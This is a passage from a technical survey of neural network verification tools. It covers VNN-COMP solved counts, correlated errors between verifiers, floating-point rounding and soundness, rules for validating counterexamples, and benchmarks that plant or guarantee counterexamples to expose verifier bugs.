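König found less variety when he analysed the results of VNN-COMP 2022. α,β-CROWN beat the other GPU-based tools almost everywhere, although Marabou, running on CPUs, solved 36 instances on convolutional and residual networks that no other tool solved. He attributes the difference mainly to the competition's smaller set of 17 image classifiers. Tuning may also contribute, since competitors adapt their settings to each benchmark and König used the defaults.

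Hardware prices also affect how verifiers compare. At the cloud rates König used, an hour on a machine with a graphics processor cost as much as 46.9 hours on a small machine without one. He therefore cut the time limit for the tools that use a graphics processor from an hour to about 77 seconds. With that limit, Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of all eight verifiers across all values of ε on the digit networks.

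Neither measure depends on whether the answers are correct. If a faulty verifier reports "verified" on an instance that no other verifier solves, its marginal contribution goes up by one.

### Solved counts in VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner and colleagues give these counts for the 3,373 instances of the main track.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
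| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the tools differ much more in what they can prove than in what they can refute.

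Together, the tools solved at least 3,166 instances, just two more than α,β-CROWN solved by itself. Adding the highest "verified" count and the highest "falsified" count on each benchmark gives 3,165, excluding "verified" answers that only ACT or SobolBox gave. The instance-by-instance times add one counterexample that only Vibecheck found. The true total may be somewhat larger, because two tools with similar counts on a benchmark may have solved different instances.

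ACT's answers on the vision transformers would add as many as 77 more. Almost all the visible gain from a portfolio of 13 tools would then be "verified" answers from ACT that no other tool confirmed, and ACT gave incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

A second strong tool is still useful as a replacement. Without α,β-CROWN, the winner, the remaining tools solved at least 3,110 instances, so a user who could not run it would have solved only slightly fewer.

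### Accepting one "verified" or requiring two

Let eᵢ be the chance that verifier i reports "verified" when the property is false. If the user accepts a "verified" answer from any tool, the chance of accepting a false one is at most

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

Let eᵢ be the chance that tool i gives a wrong answer. If the user accepts an answer from any one of the tools, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at least the largest eᵢ and at most the sum of the eᵢ. It equals the sum if no two tools are ever wrong on the same instance. If the user requires all the tools to agree, the chance is at most the smallest eᵢ, and it is zero if the tools are never all wrong on the same instance.

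Suppose 1,000 instances contain 800 true properties and 200 false ones. Verifier A proves 600 of the true properties and wrongly reports 2 of the false ones as verified. Verifier B proves 500 true properties and wrongly reports 3 false ones as verified. Their correct proofs cover 400 of the same properties.

| The user accepts if | True properties accepted | False ones, if errors never coincide | False ones, if B repeats both of A's errors |
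|---|---|---|---|
| A verifies | 600 | 2 | 2 |
| B verifies | 500 | 3 | 3 |
| Either verifies | 700 | 5 | 3 |
| Both verify | 400 | 0 | 2 |

Requiring agreement removes all the false answers when the verifiers' errors are separate, but it also loses a third of A's proofs. When the errors are shared, it loses just as many proofs and removes none of A's false answers. The share of accepted answers that are false then rises from one in 301 for A alone to one in 201.

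A less demanding safeguard is to accept any "verified" answer unless some tool finds a valid counterexample. This rule never rejects a correct "verified" answer, and VNN-COMP scores its entrants this way. However, the false answers it accepts are those whose counterexamples are hardest to find, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence in the cases where the safeguard is most needed.

The user also has to check what "verified" means for each tool. NNV and n2v both include a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and a single answer from such a method would weaken the claim for the whole portfolio.

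The 2026 results show roughly how many proofs would remain if two verifiers had to agree. The counts on each benchmark imply that between about 1,750 and 1,947 instances were verified by both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. Requiring these two to agree would therefore keep 88% to 98% of α,β-CROWN's proofs. With PyRAT as the second tool, at most 80% would remain.

### Whether agreement is independent evidence

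Using Vibecheck as the second verifier loses less coverage than using PyRAT, but Vibecheck may also be less independent. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools, as in 2025, combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

Many entrants share code, bounding techniques or developers as well as a general method. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Bright and Vibecheck have their own code but use bounding techniques that the α,β-CROWN developers published. Of these five tools, all but SuperSimple also list Gurobi as a required licence. Members of one group at Stony Brook wrote both nnenum and Vibecheck, and n2v is a Python successor to NNV from the same university as NNV. nnenum started from a different geometric method, but by 2025 it had preliminary support for bounds similar to α,β-CROWN's, according to Kaulen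 and colleagues' account of that year's competition.

PyRAT and CORA have less in common with the other verifiers. Each has its own code, and both enclose a layer's possible values in zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat faces. But they read the same network and property files as the other verifiers, so if an engineer writes the wrong input range into the property file, every verifier will correctly prove a claim about the wrong range.

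Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence decision. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

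Algirdas Avizienis and other supporters of using several program versions objected that the experiment was not a fair test because the students had not followed a proper development process. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, which their data contradicted. They had not claimed that using several versions was useless, and majority votes among three of their programs failed much less often than single programs did on average.

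Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why independent teams can produce correlated failures. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs that separate teams write both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the programs failed independently, the joint failure rate would equal the first term alone. The second term is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose θ is 10% on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000.

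The hard cases for verifiers might be unusual layers, where many developers could make a similar mistake, or properties that are only just false. The pooling fault described earlier arose more simply, from shared code.

Later work by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extends the formula to programs that use different methods, replacing the variance with the covariance between the two difficulty functions. The covariance can be small or negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is a reason to choose a second verifier with a different bounding method and different libraries, even if that reduces coverage somewhat. Nobody can calculate a pair's covariance from the number of cases each verifier solved, so multiplying their error rates is not justified.

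### How the Model Checking Contest weighs answers

The Model Checking Contest, a yearly competition for tools that analyse models of concurrent systems, also has to judge most answers without knowing the correct ones, and its 2026 rules set out a vote for doing so.

The organisers first collect the values on which a majority of tools agree, with at least three tools in agreement. A tool's *confidence* is

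C = (trusted values the tool reproduced) / (trusted values).

The rules also exclude results a tool did not compute, so C appears to measure correctness and not coverage. The organisers then decide each question by a majority vote, weighted by confidence. If only two tools answer and they disagree, the one with the higher confidence wins. If only one tool answers, its value counts only if its confidence is at least 0.997, which means it can disagree with at most 3 of 1,000 trusted values. The penalty for a wrong value is twice the reward for a right one.

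VNN-COMP penalises errors more heavily but sets no such confidence threshold for a "verified" answer that only one tool gives. With such a threshold, ACT's unconfirmed answers on the vision transformers would have counted only if ACT had agreed almost perfectly with the other tools elsewhere.

Confidence is an imperfect guide to answers that only one tool gives, because it comes from questions that at least three tools could settle. The other tools usually tried and failed to settle the question behind a lone answer. A tool may be reliable on questions that several tools can settle but use less tested code on the rest.

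Voting also suits neural network verification less well than it suits counting the states a system can reach, where a wrong count may be hard to detect except by comparing tools. One valid counterexample shows that a network violates the property, however many verifiers answer "verified", so a majority should never overrule it.

Requiring three tools would not ensure independence either, because α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple could meet the requirement while all relying on auto_LiRPA for their bounds. A user who counts votes should count tools that share bounding code as one vote, unless the tools supply proof certificates that a separate program can check.

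## Rounding errors, tolerances and hardware

Most verifiers, even those that share no code, model a network as calculating with real numbers. The network in an aircraft or a phone uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result, so a proof about the real-number model doesn't automatically hold for the deployed network.

### One sum, two answers

Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a short example in 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) the format contains only even numbers. The exact sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 is 2⁵³ + 2, but the computed sum depends on the order:

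- (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³. The number 2⁵³ + 1 does not fit the format, so the computer rounds it back to 2⁵³, and it does the same after adding the second 1.
- 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) gives 2⁵³ + 2, because both 2 and 2⁵³ + 2 fit.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and there are more than 34 million ways to group a sum of just ten numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that ONNX, the file format for networks in VNN-COMP, does not fix the order of addition. Because the order affects rounding, two machines can run the same file correctly and get slightly different outputs.

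Even a difference in the last digits can make a program violate a property. Some networks use the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, its output always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger one of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A verifier that works with real numbers would correctly prove that SoftSign's output never falls as x rises, but the 32-bit program would still violate that property.

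### Theoretical and practical soundness

Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculations and the network's. Developers can account for rounding in the verifier by using *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the interval between them always contains the exact value.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that theoretical soundness is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain the output the deployed network computes, on hardware that may behave differently from run to run.

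In the sum above, a verifier that adds the two ones first, with outward rounding, gets an interval whose lower and upper limits are both 2⁵³ + 2, which is the exact answer for real numbers. But a deployed network that adds in the other order outputs 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the network's order, it would have got the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, which contains both answers.

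A practically sound verifier therefore has to know the deployed network's order of operations and precision, or allow for every possible combination of them. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness.

Rounding errors in a network can make a verifier's answer wrong even when the verifier itself uses exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a verifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The verifier still gave false "verified" answers about networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, because its proof covers only networks that run in real arithmetic.

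### Networks that exploit the gap

In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors let an attacker find misclassified images inside regions that a complete verifier had reported as robust.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect where they are running from small numerical differences caused by the precision or the order of operations. These networks behave well in the verifier's environment and misbehave in the deployed one. All the tested verifiers were vulnerable.

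These networks were deliberately built to fool verifiers, so the result doesn't show how often verifiers are wrong about networks trained in good faith. It matters most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to check a network from an outside supplier, since the supplier controls the weights.

Murray's experiments cover both cases. The verifier he tested uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. It reports an image as verified if, under this limit, no change within distance ε could erase the correct class's lead, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Because the limit is conservative, one might expect it to absorb small rounding errors.

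Murray first searched for any false "verified" answers on three image classifiers and found 30 for each. The table shows how small the regions were. It also gives the worst-case rounding error in a sum of 3,072 products, as a share of the sum of their absolute values. This error is calculated from the standard formula (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of products and u is the largest relative error in one operation.

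| Format | u | Worst case for 3,072 products | Values of ε with false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.018% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 350% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

For comparison, the usual values of ε for these classifiers are between 0.141 and 0.3. At those values, Murray searched around every verified test image for an ordinary 8-bit image that the 32-bit network would classify differently, and found none. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters for such networks at these values of ε.

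He then altered the weights of the handwritten-digit classifier to make rounding errors about a million times larger, while the network still computed almost the same function in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still reported 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust at ε = 0.3. The search found misclassified images within that distance of 24 of those 9,549. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false answers, and the 370 made up 7.9% of that classifier's verified images.

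A user would have had warning of the altered networks from a bound on their rounding error, but not from test accuracy or the verifier's output.

### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

Rounding also undermines the check meant to settle disagreements between verifiers, which is to replay their counterexamples. When the organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 did this, they found inputs that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results.

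For the first set, the organisers required a counterexample to violate the property on their machine with no tolerance. For the second, they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Suppose an output must stay below zero, and a tool finds an input that gives +10⁻⁷ on its graphics card but −5 × 10⁻⁷ on the organisers' machine. The first rule rejects this counterexample and the second accepts it.

The table shows the effect on the main track, using figures from Kaulen and colleagues. An error here means an incorrect answer or a missing counterexample.

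| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | "Verified" answers counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 → 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 → 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 → 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 → 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 → 1,072 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | |

All 433 additional errors are "verified" answers that the organisers counted as wrong once they accepted more counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors with or without the tolerance. NNV placed fifth without the tolerance, with 796 points to nnenum's 740, but nnenum overtook it with the tolerance, by 741 points to 697.

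SobolBox, whose "verified" answers are based on sampling rather than proof, accounts for 382 of the additional errors. The other four tools account for 51, or 1.2% of their 4,129 "verified" answers.

Those 51 answers may be true. If the largest possible output is −10⁻⁷, the property holds and a verifier can prove it, yet an input that reaches −10⁻⁷ counts as a counterexample under the tolerance. But without the tolerance, a false "verified" answer can go undetected because the only known counterexample fails on the organisers' machine. So neither 62 nor 495 is the number of false proofs.

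Two tools can reach opposite results about the same network and both be right. One may prove that a property holds when the network is computed with real numbers, while the other finds an input that violates the property when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

### The 2026 validation rule

For 2026 the organisers wrote a stricter procedure, which Ladner and colleagues describe:

1. The organisers check that the submitted input lies in the input region, with no tolerance.
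2. They run the network on that input with fixed software versions (Python 3.12, ONNX 1.21.0 and version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime, the program that executes the network). The run uses an ordinary processor and not a graphics card.
3. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. The tool gets full points, and the organisers can penalise any tool that answered "verified".
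4. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance". The tool still gets full points, but the result cannot count against a tool that answered "verified".
5. Any other counterexample is incorrect.

The first step matters because a tolerance on inputs changes the claim being checked. For example, if f(x) = |x|, it is true that f(x) ≤ 1 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. If the organisers allowed inputs to fall outside this range by up to 10⁻⁴, then x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample, and they might have to accept both a proof and a refutation of the same claim. Under the 2026 rule, they would reject this input immediately.

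The fourth step protects tools whose counterexamples are genuine but lie so close to the boundary that the reference software computes a slightly different output. However, it can also give full points for a wrong answer. In the same example, a tool would get full points for reporting "falsified" with x = 1, even though the output is exactly 1, which comes within 10⁻⁴ of violating the claim but does not violate it. Some "falsified" answers in the 2026 totals may therefore rely on inputs that only come close to violating the claim.

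Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Fixing the software makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but the reference output is itself rounded and may differ from the exact output. A counterexample very close to the boundary could still change class under another implementation. The reference calculation can also run on different processors, because each tool's developers choose which rented machine to use.

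The published error counts remain hard to interpret. Of the 1,135 errors listed for the 2026 main track, 955 belong to Agate, whose developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Invalid counterexamples do not harm anyone who relies on Agate's proofs.

The competition's reference shows only what ONNX Runtime does on a rented server, so an engineer who wants to know whether a counterexample matters for a product should replay it on the product's own hardware and software.

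### A margin larger than the rounding error

The most direct remedy is to have the verifier prove that the correct class leads by more than δ, rather than by more than zero, everywhere in the region. If rounding can never change this lead by more than δ in the deployed network, the correct class still leads after rounding. The value of δ must also cover any rounding errors in the verifier's own bounds.

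Guaranteeing that δ is large enough is difficult. A fixed value such as 10⁻⁴ may suit ordinary networks, but the weights can make rounding errors far larger, as they do in Murray's altered networks, so δ has to be calculated from each network's weights.

Murray calculates it layer by layer. If D is the largest possible rounding error after one layer, the next layer can stretch that error by a factor α and add new error β of its own:

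D(next) = α · D + β.

If every layer doubles the incoming error and adds one unit, the error bound grows from 1 to 3 to 7 and reaches 1,023 after ten layers. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed. The formula for β holds for every order of addition, so it covers sums such as 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, whose computed value depends on the order.

The full test for an image x compares the correct class with each other class. Let M be the computed margin at x, L the Lipschitz constant of the margin, E₁ the largest rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ the largest rounding error anywhere within distance ε. The verifier requires

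M > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

If M is the computed margin at x and E₁ bounds its rounding error, the exact margin is at least M − E₁. Moving to another input within distance ε lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε, where L bounds how fast the margin changes. Rounding in the deployed network can lower the margin it computes there by up to another E₂. The network therefore gives the same class if M − E₁ − L·ε − E₂ is positive. With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and both errors at 0.01, an image needs a computed margin above 0.22, while a verifier that ignores rounding would accept any margin above 0.20.

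This test rejected every false answer that Murray had found, and on the altered networks it verified nothing at the usual distances. The table shows how much it reduced the share of test inputs that the verifier reported as robust on six ordinary 32-bit classifiers.

| Classifier | Ignoring rounding | With the rounding margin | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
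| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The margin removed few "verified" answers except on CIFAR-10, where it removed more than half. The 62-class character network has the same architecture but lost only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the difference. The rounding allowance grows with the size of the whole input, while the rest of the required margin grows with ε. Measured by Murray's distance, a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as large as its ε, while a character image is only about 35 times as large. On average, the rounding allowance was slightly larger than L·ε for CIFAR-10 but only 8% of L·ε for the characters.

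Part of that loss comes from loose bounds, not actual rounding. For the last column, Murray also ran each network on the image in question in 64-bit arithmetic and measured how far the 32-bit values were from the 64-bit ones. Replacing some of the worst-case bounds with these measurements recovered about half of the lost CIFAR-10 answers. The guarantee remains valid because the method adds a bound on the 64-bit run's much smaller error.

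The margin did not reduce the number of inputs verified in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method verified none. This is a problem for engineers who use lower precision to save memory and power.

Murray's method covers only fully connected networks with activation functions that add no rounding of their own, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh. He checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Rocq, but he did not prove that the Python program applying it is correct. The method never splits the region, so it proves less than branch and bound could on a hard network. A branch-and-bound verifier could use the same kind of error bound by setting its δ to E₂.

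### Verifiers that account for rounding themselves

Some verifiers, such as GPUPoly in ERAN, include the network's rounding in their bounds. Murray ran GPUPoly's analysis for 32-bit networks on five image classifiers, and it proved almost nothing on four of them. He then built a more lenient version that leaves out some of the rounding. On three of the five classifiers, that version still lost most of the "verified" answers given by an analysis that ignores the network's rounding. Outward rounding widens the interval at every step, and over many layers the widening can exceed the margin.

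PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness, but in the 2026 competition report they limit the claim to CPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in the 2025 competition and on one with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover some of its 2026 answers. A user who needs this guarantee should run PyRAT on a CPU and ask the developers whether its bounds still hold when the deployed network adds numbers in a different order.

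Engineers can also fix the deployed network's hardware, software library, batch size and order of operations, so that a verifier has only one version of the arithmetic to cover. If the network runs entirely in integer arithmetic, the order of additions does not change the sum unless a number becomes too large for the format. The verifier must then check the integer network rather than the floating-point one it came from.

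### Verifying the program code

In 2025 Lucas Cordeiro and colleagues called for verifying the program that runs the network rather than a mathematical description of the network. General-purpose software verifiers can already do this in principle. They read C code, follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, and take the order of operations from the code.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and uses it to test eight software verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds per program. For 581 of the programs, the researchers know the correct answer from the way they built the problem or from checking every possible 32-bit input. The other 331 are taken from VNN-COMP 2022. Their expected answers come from counterexamples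 that still work on the C code or, where there were none, from "verified" answers given by neural network verifiers that reason about real numbers.

| Verifier | Correct | False "verified" | False "falsified" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
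| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not make an unsafe network look safe. Only PeSCo gave false "verified" answers, and they made up almost a third of its "verified" total.

Nearly all the wrong answers came in the first few seconds, while correct ones arrived throughout the 900 seconds, so a longer time limit added mostly correct answers. The timing also suggests that the errors come from how the tools model the program rather than from mistakes in long searches. CBMC, for instance, often treats a function such as the exponential as able to return almost any number, and then reports a violation that the real function could never cause. Running the program on the reported input exposes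 such an error.

The researchers tried to fix this by giving the tools the source code of the mathematical functions. With one library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct answers. But PeSCo's false "verified" answers rose from 10 to 27, and CPAchecker, which had made no errors before, gave 17 false alarms.

The software version mattered even more. The 2022 version of ESBMC gave 234 false "verified" answers on these programs, and the 2023 version gave 210. Its developers, who also created the benchmark, traced these high counts to a faulty algorithm that nobody had noticed until they released the first NeuroCodeBench. The 2024 version gave no false "verified" answers, and the 2025 version gave 10. The 2026 version again gave none, but it solved only 114 problems, half as many as the year before.

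Network size also limits what the tools can solve. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers, 3% of those about small controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and none of those about networks that estimate probability densities. The controllers and density networks come from VNN-COMP, and most have only a few hundred neurons.

The replay problem also appeared in the C translations of those networks. The researchers reran the VNN-COMP counterexamples on the C code, and for 2 of the 208 properties that verifiers had refuted, none of the 11 submitted counterexamples still worked.

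For now, software verifiers are most useful for small parts of a network's code, such as a single activation function. They could complement a rounding margin by guaranteeing a limit on the rounding error of the code that computes sigmoid and tanh. Extending Murray's calculation to those functions would require such a limit.

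## Wrong "verified" answers and how they are found

In 2023 the verifier Marabou returned "verified" on every instance of a VNN-COMP benchmark of small vision transformers, and no other entrant found a counterexample to contradict it. *SoundnessBench* reports that the answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. The benchmark stayed in the competition, and ACT's 200 unconfirmed "verified" answers in 2026 also came from it.

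For most instances nobody knows the true answer, so a false "verified" is detected only if someone produces a counterexample. If a verifier gives F false "verified" answers, and each has a probability r of being refuted by a valid counterexample, the expected number of detected errors is r·F. If r is 5%, a verifier with 20 false "verified" answers will have one detected error on average, and a 36% chance of having none.

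Some benchmark designers try to raise r. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of CIFAR-100 photographs in which the α,β-CROWN team kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. The benefit is limited because most verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples. If the search finds one, the verifier reports "falsified" and never runs the code that could produce a false proof. To test that code, a benchmark needs counterexamples that the quick search misses.

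### Planting counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* creates such instances by training networks to have planted counterexamples. Each network gets ten random inputs with a planted counterexample nearby and ten without, so that developers cannot assume every property is false. Each planted counterexample lies close to a corner of the input region, with every input value changed by at least 98% of ε.

Training then pursues two goals that conflict. The network must misclassify the planted points, but it must classify everything else in the region correctly, including the inputs that an attack would try. Two techniques make this possible:

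- Training stops pushing a planted point once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find. In a test on four settings, this cap raised the average number of hidden counterexamples per network from between 0 and 1.2 to between 5.8 and 10.
- The network trains on the results of the last 300 rounds of attacks, not just the latest round. When it trained only on the latest round, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

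Finally, the researchers attacked each region from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, and also with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They discarded every planted instance on which an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks.

The survivors are hard to find because the network is wrong only in a tiny area around them. The researchers measured this on two networks, one with an ε of 0.5 and the other with an ε of 0.2. On average, changing the input values by less than 0.001 was enough to restore the correct answer.

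### The bugs in three verifiers

The table shows how many planted instances each verifier wrongly reported as verified, with a 100-second time limit. Where two numbers appear, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second for splitting on inputs.

| Kind of network | Planted instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 137 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
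| Average pooling | 20 | 10, 7 | 10, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh | 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 19 | Not supported | Not supported |

The pooling errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, the library they share. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it at each position. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the layer used a different step. For example, in a row of five values, a window three values wide fits three times if it moves one place at a time, but only once if it moves three. The library's developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases.

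Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors. Its developers suspect the way it works with Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems.

No verifier found a counterexample on any of the tanh or transformer networks, so an ordinary comparison between tools would have counted all 29 of Marabou's false answers as correct. The one warning sign, which also appeared in the 2023 competition, was that Marabou verified 100% of the transformer instances without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified none.

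The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved nothing on the pooling and tanh networks, even on instances without planted counterexamples, so they could not have given a false proof there. One test also failed to reveal the pooling fault. Neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT wrongly verified any instance of a third pooling network, although it had the same layers and ten planted counterexamples.

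### How large a fault must be to show up

The researchers also deliberately put faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and measured how large each fault had to be before *SoundnessBench* exposed it. They used four small convolutional networks.

One fault shrank the input region and the bounds inside the network. A shrinkage of 3% is enough to leave every planted counterexample outside the region the verifier examines, but the first false "verified" appeared only at a shrinkage between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. At the shrinkages in between, the faulty verifiers probably ran out of time before they could complete a false proof.

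The other fault discarded a random share of the new branches after each split. The test detected it only when the share reached 38% to 45%, so a verifier that lost 30% of its new branches would have passed. The tree's growth rate may explain this threshold. A split turns one branch into two, so if the verifier loses a share β of them, 2(1 − β) remain on average. At β = 30% that is 1.4, and the tree can keep growing until time runs out. Near 50% the tree stops growing, so the verifier finishes and reports "verified".

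A test with planted counterexamples is more likely to expose a fault when the verifier is strong and the time limit is long. A fault that goes unnoticed in a test with a 100-second limit could still produce false proofs for a user who allows an hour.

### Instances that are robust by construction

The opposite approach is to build networks for which the property is certainly true. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, present VeriStress-GT, a program that generates such instances in nine ways. Three of them give the idea:

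- For an input x between a and b, the expression t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) always equals t, because both ReLUs are off. Any network placed behind it receives a constant, so its output cannot change, however large and complicated it is.
- If b is greater than c, then ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately misses this. With s between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = −0.1, intervals allow a difference as low as −0.9.
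- For a small ReLU network, an optimisation solver can compute the exact radius at which some other class first catches up. Any ε below that radius gives a robust instance, and an ε just below it gives a very tight one.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, using a 32-core CPU and a time limit of 600 seconds. The correct answer for every instance is "verified".

| Verifier | Verified | Falsified (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
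|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers reported a counterexample when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius, for example 0.0999 when the exact radius was 0.1. Running the network on the reported input can often expose such a false counterexample.

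Some labels are less certain than others. For 22 instances on polynomial networks, the label is based on a numerical search from 50 starting points that found no violation, which is not a proof. The exact radius comes from a solver that normally has its own tolerances, and some instances set ε to 0.9999 times that radius.

The property is true in all 225 of these instances, so they cannot reveal a false "verified". A program that always printed "verified" would get a perfect score. Troxell and colleagues had to run a separate test to find a bug that produced false "verified" answers. In that test, they set ε slightly larger than the exact radius, so that a counterexample had to exist.

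The bug affected properties with an "or" in them. Suppose an image belongs to class A and the other classes are B and C. A counterexample exists if B can score higher than A or if C can. In an optional early step, the verifier checked these two conditions in turn but kept only the last result. If B could score higher than A and C could not, it reported "verified". Listing the classes in a different order could have changed the answer. The developers accepted a fix that makes the step report "verified" only after ruling out every condition.

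This was an ordinary case, since VNN-COMP's format expresses robustness with several classes in the same way. The paper does not name the verifier because the paper was under anonymous review.

### What the difficulty profile says about timeouts

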